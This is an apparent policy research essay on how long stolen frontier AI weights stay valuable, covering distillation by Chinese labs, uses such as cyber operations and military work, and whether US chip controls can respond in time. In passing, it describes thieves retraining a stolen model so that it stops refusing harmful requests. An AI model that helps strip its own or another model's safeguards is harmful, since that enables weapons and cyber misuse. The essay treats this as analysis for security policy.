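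Scaling01 forecast a longer window for Claude Mythos Preview, a slightly stronger Anthropic model launched on 7 April 2026. If their own trends continue, Moonshot and Zhipu (also known as Z.AI) would match it in late December, nearly nine months after launch. On the trend for Chinese models as a whole, matching it would take 11 months. Anthropic published no score for Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's index, so scaling01 converted a score from Anthropic's own version of the index, which adds some uncertainty.

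Most of this evidence falls between five and nine months. The Fable 5 case is at the short end, and it may overrate Kimi K3.1 Pro because it relies on a single index.

### Why the real gap may be larger

Developers know what is in public benchmarks and can train their models to do well on them, even without meaning to cheat. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro appeared to be about two months behind the frontier, while CAISI estimated eight months at nearly the same time.

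The difference came mostly from tests that DeepSeek hadn't reported, some of which nobody outside a small group had seen:

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| University-level science questions, public | 90% | 96% |
| Competition mathematics (PUMaC 2024), public | 96% | 96% |
| Rewriting programs in another language, not public | 44% | 78% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2), not public | 46% | 79% |

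To combine its results, CAISI used a method from school testing that estimates the difficulty of every question and the ability of every student together. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800. Each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a given task, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times V4 Pro's.

CAISI is part of a government that would like American models to be ahead, but it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check its set-up. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found the same pattern, with a gap of four to six months on the public ones and eight to ten months on the private ones.

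Benchmark scores also don't show how much computing a model needed to get them. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz guessed that Kimi K3 was about six months behind. He also noted that all its benchmark results were at maximum effort, typically with many more tokens than Fable or GPT-5.6 Sol used in similar tests. This matters to a thief short of chips because a model that needs twice as many tokens for the same answer serves half as many users on the same chips.

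But for some uses, the gap is smaller than any of these averages. Mozilla finds that either kind of model can handle tasks that take a person less than eight hours. A thief who only wanted help with such tasks would gain little from stealing a model, because they could download one.

### Copying a model without stealing its weights

A developer can narrow the gap through distillation, which means training its own model on another model's answers. Distillation can be legal or illegal, and it requires only an account with the other model's provider, not the model's weights.

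In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling American AI models on a huge scale. According to the agencies' *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the companies collected billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, often through resellers that hid who the customer was. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew.

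The advisory describes distillation, which is copying from a model's outputs, rather than theft of weights. It calls distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and says it significantly shortens their development times, but doesn't say by how many months. Some of its dates can't be right. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied from between late 2024 and mid-2025, but according to Epoch AI's records, they came out in August and September 2025. The main accusation could still be true, but the details need checking.

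Distillation can work quickly. The agencies say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Moonshot announced K3 only 37 days after Fable 5's release, so it must have collected and used the data within a few weeks, unless it had access earlier.

Chinese companies have been distilling American models since at least late 2024, so the gaps measured in 2026 already reflect distillation. Shortening the window by a few more months to account for it would count it twice. If American companies learned to block distillation, the gaps would probably grow, and stolen weights would stay useful for longer.

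Copying from outputs also seems to work better for some abilities than for others. The British and American government testers UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 within a week of its announcement (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). They asked it to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. It never ran its own code on the target, the most serious kind of attack, while the best American models did so in 20 of the 41 cases on average.

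The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the difference. The public versions of American models have safeguards against this kind of work, so a company copying their answers would get few good examples to learn from. Stolen weights would not have this gap, so they are most valuable for the abilities that developers try to withhold.

### What a thief could do with the weights

In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee lists reasons to steal weights and is sceptical about several of them. The table starts from that list and adds military work, cyber operations and training a successor. Its estimates of how long the weights stay useful are rough and assume the model is stolen on the day of its release.

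| Use | What ends the advantage | Rough window | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling access | A better or cheaper model on the same market | None to a few weeks, longer inside China | The revenue |
| Military and intelligence work | Other models that do the task as well | 5 to 9 months | Information already gathered |
| Cyber operations | Other models that attack as well, or better defences | 4 to 7 months, longer for the hardest attacks | Access to networks, flaws nobody has fixed |
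| Training a successor | The thief's own model catches up | 5 to 9 months, though a few weeks may be enough | The successor |
| Speeding up AI research | Other models that help researchers as much | 5 to 9 months, none for some tasks | The research results |
| Misuse without safeguards | Open-weight models that can do the same harm | 5 to 9 months | The ability to do harm |

**Selling access** to a stolen model is the only use that the victim would end directly by releasing a better one. Banerjee doubts that selling access would ever be profitable, because a state such as Russia lacks the chips and the scale to match OpenAI's prices. A stolen model that the victim had not yet released could be an exception, but the victim would probably respond by releasing its own best model.

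American companies restrict access to their models in China, so a Chinese seller of a stolen model would mainly have to compete with Chinese models, which are cheap. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to use than the most cost-competitive comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. Selling the stolen model openly would also risk exposing the theft, since its developer could have trained it to give a telltale answer to a secret phrase.

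The thief could instead sell the weights themselves. Banerjee thinks other states might pay $100 million or more, but questions whether weights are worth that much when open-weight models are only a couple of months behind. Even a buyer with no AI industry of its own could download an equally capable model once one is released, so the price of the stolen weights should fall quickly as the model ages.

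**Military and intelligence agencies** could use a stolen model to search intercepted messages, analyse satellite images or plan operations without sending secrets to a foreign company. Banerjee mentions mass surveillance and weapons development. None of the benchmarks above tests these tasks, so the general gap is only a rough guide. An agency that translates a year's backlog of messages in the first two months has already gained much of the model's value, and it keeps the translations when a better model becomes available.

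An agency could also study the stolen model to learn where it makes mistakes. That knowledge would stay useful for as long as the victim's government relied on the same model, or a closely related one with the same weaknesses, regardless of how good the thief's other models were.

**Cyber operations** are the best-measured single use. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* finds that recent open-weight models match closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a similar lag for Zhipu's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index.

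Stolen weights could stay useful longer for difficult attacks. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models did so in six and seven.

Simpler attacks no longer require a stolen model. In a controlled test, Epoch AI had GLM-5.3 study Firefox security fixes that hadn't yet reached users and build attacks on the unfixed versions. It succeeded against six versions, for about $1,000 each.

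A newer model can shorten this window even if only the victim has it, because defenders can use it to find and fix flaws that attackers would have exploited with the stolen one. But an attacker who has already broken into a network can often stay there after the flaw is fixed, so the first weeks after a theft are likely to be the most dangerous.

**Training a successor** on the stolen model's answers would be a form of distillation without the usual obstacles. The thief could ask as many questions as its chips allowed, without the risk of having an account banned. It could also read the model's full reasoning, which the American agencies say Chinese companies use special techniques to extract, and record the probability the model gives to every possible next word, which teaches a new model more than the chosen word alone.

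The successor would still be useful after the stolen model no longer was. But a model's answers mostly help another model catch up to it rather than surpass it, and the companies in the advisory already collect answers from released models. A theft would help them most by giving them what they can't get that way, such as answers that safeguards block.

**AI research** could benefit for longer, because the thief keeps any discoveries made with the stolen model after the model stops being useful. In Banerjee's hypothetical example, a future model makes research five times as fast, so a thief would do 30 months of research in six months if it had enough computing power for the experiments.

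The benefit of a stolen model should be measured against the models the thief already has. If the thief's own models make its research 1.3 times as fast and the stolen one makes it 1.5 times as fast, the theft speeds up research by only 15%, a gain of about one month of progress every six months. On some research tasks, the stolen model might not help. Scaling01 notes that Kimi K3 equals Fable 5 on a test of writing efficient code for AI chips, and researchers need such code for their experiments.

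The risk of **misuse after removing the safety training** depends on whether the model can do a particular harmful thing, not on whether it is the best model. A thief with the weights can train the model further so that it stops refusing harmful requests. If the model can then help somebody make a weapon, it can still do so five years later.

The theft stops making a difference once an open-weight model can give the same help. The safeguards on Kimi K3, an open-weight model, did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks in the British and American tests. Better closed models don't make the theft irrelevant, because their safeguards still apply. Improved defences might, but they would have to work against the harm itself, not just against the stolen model.

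Banerjee also considers activists who publish a stolen model because they believe AI should be open. Publishing it would end the thief's advantage the same day, because everybody else could download the model, but the risk of misuse would be greater than if one government had kept it secret.

### Why an unreleased model is worth more

Weights stolen before a model's release stay useful for longer, by however long the developer would have kept the model private. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the scores in his comparison earlier with private models. According to scaling01, Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch. Fable 5, a public model of similar strength, followed in June.

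If Kimi K3.1 Pro was as good as both of them when its weights came out on 4 November, the date of the theft would have changed the window as follows, ignoring the time needed to get the model running:

| Date of theft | Stage | Window |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | In use inside Anthropic | 8.3 months |
| 7 April | Launch of Mythos Preview | 6.9 months |
| 9 June | Public release of Fable 5 | 4.9 months |
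| 9 September | Three months after that release | 1.8 months |

If Moonshot matched Mythos Preview only in late December, as scaling01 forecast, the windows for the first two dates would be about seven weeks longer. The February version may also have differed from the one Anthropic launched.

The months before a model's release are worth more to a thief than the months after it. Nobody outside the company can rent an unreleased model or train on its answers, so the thief has something competitors can't copy. Defenders elsewhere also haven't been able to use the model to fix their own software. Banerjee sees decent value in such a theft if the model speeds up AI research, and less if it doesn't. That seems too narrow, because an unreleased model that is good at cyberattacks could do a lot of damage before anyone knew what it was capable of.

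### Why weights help less with the next model

Stolen weights give the thief a finished model but only part of the knowledge needed to build a better one. They reveal the model's architecture, meaning how its layers are arranged, but not much about how the company chose its data or trained the model. Banerjee therefore expects a thief to learn little about AI research from the weights alone.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), makes the same distinction between stolen weights and stolen training methods. A thief can use stolen weights at once, without doing any research. A training method is useful only to a thief with chips, data and engineers, who can then apply it to one model after another. The report's example is training a model on people's ratings of its answers. Someone who had stolen that idea before it was published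 wouldn't have had a working model, but could have improved every model they trained from then on.

Methods also go out of date, although less predictably than weights. Some stay valuable for a few weeks and others for years, depending on how soon someone else discovers the same method or a better one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite research on language models from 2012 to 2023, in which better methods halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. That is faster than the 9 to 16 months in the studies *GATE* uses, and the 2012 to 2023 data end before the current generation of models.

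At that rate, a model that cost $100 million in computing to train could cost $50 million to reproduce after eight months and $25 million after 16, even if chips got no cheaper. This is one reason other developers catch up with a stolen model with less computing power than its maker had.

The same report says that the computing power used to train leading models has grown about fivefold a year. Combined with a halving every eight months in the computing power needed for a given result, which is a 2.8-fold gain a year, that growth makes the leaders' training runs effectively about 14 times as powerful each year. A developer with a fifth of the leader's computing power, growing equally fast and using equally good methods, would be about seven months behind. This is close to Epoch AI's average lag for Chinese models, though the match could easily be a coincidence.

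The calculation helps to compare stealing a method with stealing weights. A developer behind the leader might steal a method that halves its computing needs and that only the leader knows. If its other methods are already as good as the leader's, the theft will put it about three months ahead of where it would otherwise have been, and it will keep that gain in later models until the method becomes common knowledge. If it steals only the weights, it will immediately have a model as good as the leader's, but its own next model will be about as far behind as before, apart from what it learned by using the stolen one.

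A thief may not have to choose between weights and training secrets, since Banerjee thinks that anyone able to steal a company's weights has probably stolen many of its training secrets too. The useful window would then cover only the time the stolen model itself was worth running. The secrets could keep improving the thief's later models long after that window closed.

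## Whether a chip penalty can act before stolen weights lose their value

Stolen weights start losing value on the day of the theft. A chip penalty can't begin until the victim's government has discovered the theft, identified the thief, chosen a response and written a rule. Installation delays and stockpiles then postpone the penalty's effect. On reasonable assumptions, a ban on finished chips comes too late to limit the use of the stolen model, but cutting off rented compute might limit it in time.

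### From the theft to a rule

No government is publicly known to have tightened chip controls because somebody stole frontier weights. The closest American precedents involve distillation and smuggling, and in both cases the political decision took much longer than the legal work.

Theft is detected fastest when the thief releases a product. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 around 16 July 2026, and by 23 July a White House official had accused the company of distilling American models and using banned chips (Stan, 2026, *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*). An intelligence agency that runs a stolen model in secret releases no product that could expose the theft. CSIS expects China to hide its major breakthroughs and suggests that the United States may discover them one to two years late.

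Even a public accusation may not lead to a penalty such as placement on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's blacklist of foreign organisations that need a licence to buy American technology. AI companies disclosed industrial-scale distillation in February 2026. By mid-October, the government had still not listed any company for it, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). That eight-month delay is already longer than many stolen models stay useful.

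By June 2026, an interagency panel had approved blacklisting DeepSeek, CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, as Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*.

Megaspeed, the Singapore firm suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, waited even longer for its listing. The dates come from *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026):

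- **2024:** the US inquiry began.
- **May 2025:** the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed.
- **June 2025:** Nvidia stopped selling to the firm.
- **23 November 2026:** the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on the Entity List.

The government acted 17 months after Nvidia did. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that four agencies had wanted to blacklist Megaspeed "for months" but that "Commerce has the pen" (Rogelberg, 2026, *Scott Bessent says Treasury wanted to blacklist Megaspeed 'for months'*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had argued that export restrictions would inflame the trade war with China. The government blacklisted Megaspeed less than two weeks after the scandal forced Jensen Huang to resign from Nvidia.

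| Step | Fast case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the theft | Days, if the thief releases a product | 1 to 2 years, if the thief hides it |
| Naming the thief | About a week (Kimi K3) | Months |
| Deciding to act | Under two weeks (Megaspeed, after the scandal) | 8 months or more (distillation) |
| Writing the rule | Days for a listing | About two months or more for a new kind of control |

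The last figure comes from the rule on rented compute. Officials were reportedly ready to share a draft in September 2026 and put the rule into force in November.

A new chip rule could therefore follow a theft within three months, though that is optimistic. The theft of a complete frontier model would probably alarm US officials more than distillation did, so they would decide faster. But the fear of Chinese retaliation that delayed the DeepSeek listing would still apply.

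### Both clocks in one example

Suppose that a stolen model stays useful for seven months, the government needs three months to impose a control, and new chips take six months to install. The number of months in which the control limits the rival during the window is:

**months of effect = useful window − months to a rule − installation delay**

For a ban on finished chips, this gives 7 − 3 − 6 = −2, so the first shortfall appears in month 9, two months after the window closes. Ending rented access has no installation delay, so it reduces the rival's computing power for the last four months of the window. If rented chips are 30% of the rival's compute and the cut-off is complete, the rival loses about 19% of the computing power it would have had over the seven months.

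A real cut-off would probably be weaker than the one in the example. With the 90-day grace period of the November 2026 rule, the example cut-off would act for only one month.

The next table uses different assumptions. Its shortfalls come from the earlier formula, applied to a ban that blocks 60% of deliveries to a stock that would otherwise double every year.

| Change to the example | Months of effect, chip ban | Shortfall from the ban when the window closes | Months of effect, rental cut-off |
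|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% | 4 |
| Rule on the day of the theft | 1 | 4% | 7 |
| Rule after 8 months | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Installation takes 3 months | 1 | 4% | 4 |
| Window of 5 months | 0 | 0% | 2 |
| Window of 10 months | 1 | 4% | 7 |
| Window of 14 months | 5 | 17% | 11 |
| Rule after 1 month, installation 3 months, window 10 months | 6 | 20% | 9 |

A very long window is the only realistic single change that makes the chip ban strong. A 14-month window would match the largest gap Epoch AI has recorded between Chinese and American models. With the original three and six months, the window must last almost 12 months for the ban to cause even a 10% shortfall. The rental cut-off is much more robust, but it fails completely if the government takes as long to act as it did over distillation.

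Controls further up the supply chain come later still:

| Months after the theft | What happens |
|---|---|
| 3 | The rule takes effect, and rented access ends if there is no grace period |
| 7 | The useful window closes |
| 9 | A ban on finished chips causes its first shortfall |
| 21 to 26 | A ban on servicing chipmaking tools has its full effect, if factories stop within a year |
| 22 to 29 | A memory ban starts to reduce deployed compute, if the rival has a stockpile like China's in 2024 |
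| 27 to 39 | A ban on new tools starts to reduce deployed compute, if the rival has no machines in storage |
| 63 to 75 | The same ban takes effect, if the rival has three years of machines in storage |

A new ban on memory sales could affect Huawei sooner today because the company has probably used most of its old stockpile. But the United States already bans these sales, so tighter enforcement could cut off only smuggled memory. Epoch AI estimates that chips made with memory smuggled in 2026 account for about 5% of Huawei's output this year.

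### How many chips a stolen model needs

Suppose the stolen model has a trillion weights of one byte each. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so two servers with eight H100s each can hold the model and have 280 gigabytes left for the stored context of users' conversations.

Together the 16 chips can read all the weights about 54 times a second. Each reading produces one token for each of 64 conversations, so the chips can generate at most 3,400 tokens a second. Imperfect software and the time spent reading the stored context might halve this, to roughly 100 tokens a second per chip, or 25 per conversation.

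| Use | Assumption | H100s needed | Share of the 1.8 million H100-equivalents in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small intelligence team | 50 analysts with two conversations each | 32 | 0.002% |
| Research agents | 10,000 agents working nonstop | 2,500 to 10,000 | 0.1% to 0.6% |
| Experiments for those agents | 10 chips per agent | 100,000 | 6% |
| Public chat service | 100 million users, 10,000 tokens a day each | 210,000 | 12% |
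| Public agent service | 100 million users, 100,000 tokens a day each | 2.1 million | 117% |

The figure for research agents is higher to allow for long tasks that fill more memory. The figures for the public services are based on the assumption that chips are busy 55% of the time, as in Corvino's count. His figure for casual chatbot users is far lower because they ask for short answers from models that need much less computing power.

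All these numbers are rough. A model five times as large would need about five times as many chips, or 160 for the intelligence team. The shares also overstate the burden on China, because measuring its H20s in H100-equivalents understates how well they run models.

No plausible chip control could stop the intelligence team from using the stolen model. The team could run it on four servers, and a national shortfall in computing power of 20% or even 70% would not force the government to switch them off. Larger intelligence jobs would also be feasible. A thousand chips could translate 100 million intercepted messages, at 100 tokens per translation, in a little over a day.

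The research agents also take little compute to run. Their experiments use far more, and competing with other Chinese developers for 100,000 chips would be difficult even without a new penalty.

Chip scarcity matters most when the stolen model is used to run a public service. The agent service in the table would need more H100s than China has H100-equivalents on its soil, but only about 13% of the 16 million that American cloud companies have. Part of the difference between the Chinese and American stocks comes from chip controls imposed years earlier. Because those controls were already limiting China's stock when the model was stolen, they restrict its large-scale uses from the start.

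### The penalty falls on the next models

A chip penalty imposed after a theft mostly affects the models the thief builds next. Moonshot expects the usual six months between its major releases to stretch to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Alibaba and Tencent probably depend less on rented chips than Moonshot does, so their delays would be shorter.

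Slowing down the next models can also keep the stolen one useful for longer, because many of the models that would overtake it are Chinese. Suppose a rental cut-off in month 3 halves the speed of progress at every Chinese developer. The remaining four months of catching up would take eight, so the stolen model would stay useful until month 11 instead of month 7. American companies also publish open-weight models, which might overtake it before then.

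The thief would still be worse off overall. It would fall further behind the leading American models, and the stolen copy would be more valuable to it only because its alternatives were worse. But a government that mainly fears cyberattacks with the stolen model should not expect a chip penalty to reduce that danger quickly.

### Whether a lead of months is decisive

How much the delay matters depends on how soon AI gives one country a lasting advantage. Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) argued that the first nation to develop powerful AI would gain "a decisive strategic advantage". It defined powerful AI as systems that match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and can work on their own for days or weeks. It estimated that such systems might emerge by 2027.

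Anthropic argued for acting early. In its view, a model's abilities depend heavily on the computing power used to train it, and the cost gap grows every year because controls hold China to a fixed level of chip technology while American chips keep improving. It warned that by 2027, countries limited to older chips could pay ten times as much for training. It also argued that delay would give China time to smuggle and stockpile chips.

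Anthropic cited Epoch AI data as a sign that the controls were working. The data showed that since late 2021, American labs had increased their training compute fivefold a year, and Chinese labs only threefold. But the first broad chip controls came in October 2022, almost a year after the Chinese slowdown began, so they can't have started it, though they may have prolonged it.

The argument has since become more urgent. According to Rhodium Group, Anthropic and its allies believe that AI systems able to build their own successors are only months away. Anthropic also wants limits on the speed of frontier development for safety reasons. Goujon and Reynolds point out that if such AI is that powerful and dangerous, the United States cannot safely slow down unless China does too.

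Huang and others see AI that improves AI as another step in normal development, and don't expect a sudden point at which the leader wins. Both sides have commercial interests, since Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and Nvidia wants to sell them chips.

CSIS argues instead that the deciding factor is whether China can gather enough chips for one leading developer. It thinks China can probably match American training clusters of several hundred thousand chips. In its view, controls will matter most later, when a single model needs millions of chips, which it expects by 2030.

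The next table gives the share of total computing power that the rival would lose between the theft and the date when the lead becomes decisive. As in the earlier worked example, the rule comes in month 3.

| Lead becomes decisive | Loss from the chip ban alone | Loss if all rented compute also ends |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months after the theft | 0% | 19% |
| 12 months | 2% | 26% |
| 24 months | 19% | 41% |
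| 36 months | 34% | 53% |

If Anthropic is right about the timing, a chip ban imposed after a theft would be almost useless, and most of the protection would have to come from better security and chip controls already in place before the theft. The stolen model would also be much more dangerous, because the thief could use it to do AI research during the months that matter most. The thief's main constraint would then be the number of chips it had for experiments.

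If Huang is right about gradual effects, waiting nine months for the penalty does the United States little harm, and losing a third of its computing power over three years would still hurt the rival. But a seven-month lead would also be worth less, so the theft would do less damage. Huang's supporters would add that the penalty strengthens Huawei, so they could accept everything in the table and still oppose the ban.

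A delayed ban makes the most sense between these positions, if AI speeds up research substantially but the contest lasts several more years. The thief would then be short of computing power while it was becoming more valuable.

### The penalty as a threat

A penalty that takes effect too late to limit use of the stolen model could still deter the theft. A thief who expects to lose a year of growth in computing power may decide that seven months with a better model isn't worth it.

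In the worked example, the control leaves the rival 12.6 months behind in computing power after three years. Suppose, crudely, that the rival values a month of lost computing growth as much as a month of lead in models. The threat then deters the theft only if the rival thinks the chance of the penalty is above about 55%, which is the 7 months gained by the theft divided by the 12.6 months lost. That chance would have to be higher to deter a rival that cares more about the present or expects the contest to end soon.

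The penalty also has to take away something the rival still has. Ending legal imports, which probably supplied about 10% of China's new computing power in 2026, would leave China after three years about a month and a half behind where it would otherwise have been. That delay is too short to deter a theft, even if the penalty were certain.

Cutting off rented compute is a better threat because it does harm immediately and nobody can stockpile rented compute. The November 2026 rule has already reduced the access that BIS could threaten to cut off. But if BIS licenses some existing services, it could revoke those licences after a theft, so the rule may also have given it a useful new penalty.

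Credibility is the weakest part of a chip penalty. In July 2026, US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese AI developers (SiliconANGLE, *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers*, 2026). Three months later, no developer was on the Entity List for distillation.

Retaliation has also worked for China. The Affiliates Rule of September 2025 extended restrictions to an estimated 20,000 companies in China (Koren and Spicher, 2026, *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008*). China retaliated, and the United States suspended the rule that November. BIS added names to the Entity List every 35 days on average from 2018 to 2024, but it added none from October 2025 until at least late June 2026.

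A national penalty may also not affect the person who decides to steal. An intelligence agency doesn't lose money when Alibaba can't get chips, so the threat works only if Beijing cares about the loss and controls the agency. Putting one company on the Entity List targets the penalty better. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, argues that a listing also serves as a warning to cloud providers and chip distributors not to deal with the company. But listed companies can change their names. Koren and Spicher describe an Iranian case in which BIS had to update one company's listing twice for this reason.

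Announcing the penalty in advance also encourages stockpiling, as the 2024 memory rule did. But unused chips lose value quickly, and a sudden rush of orders might warn the victim. The rival has less chance to prepare for a threat against rented compute, servicing or future licences than for one against finished chips.

### Standing controls, prepared controls and faster responses

Standing controls work without anyone having to detect a theft, attribute it or decide how to respond. They are the only chip controls that can limit an undetected thief, and they restrict large-scale uses of stolen weights from the first day. But a country already under strict controls has less to lose by stealing. Standing controls also cost American companies sales every year, whether or not anybody steals a model.

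A government could instead prepare a penalty in advance. Just Security, an online journal on law and national security, argues for using existing legal powers to respond to distillation, escalating in planned stages. IAPS wants the White House to state publicly which powers it would use and how it would enforce them. Preparing the rule in advance would save weeks or months of drafting, and a clear commitment might make the threat more believable.

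In the worked example, cutting the time needed to issue a rule from three months to one would keep the rental cut-off in force for six months of the window instead of four. The ban on finished chips would still come too late, because it would first cause a shortfall in month 7, when the window closes.

Existing law is too slow to trigger a chip penalty automatically before stolen weights lose their value. A 2023 law on trade-secret theft requires the president to identify foreign thieves in a report to Congress, but the report need only come once a year. If a theft happens just after one report, the next could be almost 12 months away.

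In April 2026 a House committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would require assessments of attacks that extract AI models, create a public list of those responsible and authorise sanctions, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026).

Even a rule set to take effect automatically on a fixed date depends on political will. When BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule, it set the restrictions to return automatically on 10 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). BIS then extended the suspension to January 2027. The automatic date still had some value because officials had to act to keep the rule from returning.

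Faster responses would help most with rented compute. In November 2026 Senator Pete Ricketts proposed forcing the Commerce Department to decide within 30 days whether to blacklist Megaspeed, with temporary restrictions in the meantime. A similar procedure for stolen weights would let the government act before investigators finished checking the evidence.

Officials can also approach a provider directly. Rogelberg cites a New York Times report that Trump officials asked Oracle about cancelling a $7 billion deal to lease chips to Tencent. Lutnick's deputy objected because the cancellation would stop a shipment of 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips. If each chip counts as 2.5 H100s, that contract would equal about a quarter of the computing power China rented, by Zakaria's count.

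Acting quickly increases the risk of mistakes. Chris McGuire questioned whether the Megaspeed listing could block chip sales, because it left out a footnote that usually extends such bans to goods made abroad. BIS rejected that reading. Accusing the wrong company would be a worse mistake, and early evidence about a theft is often incomplete. Temporarily suspending rented access limits the damage from a false accusation, since the provider can restore service within days.
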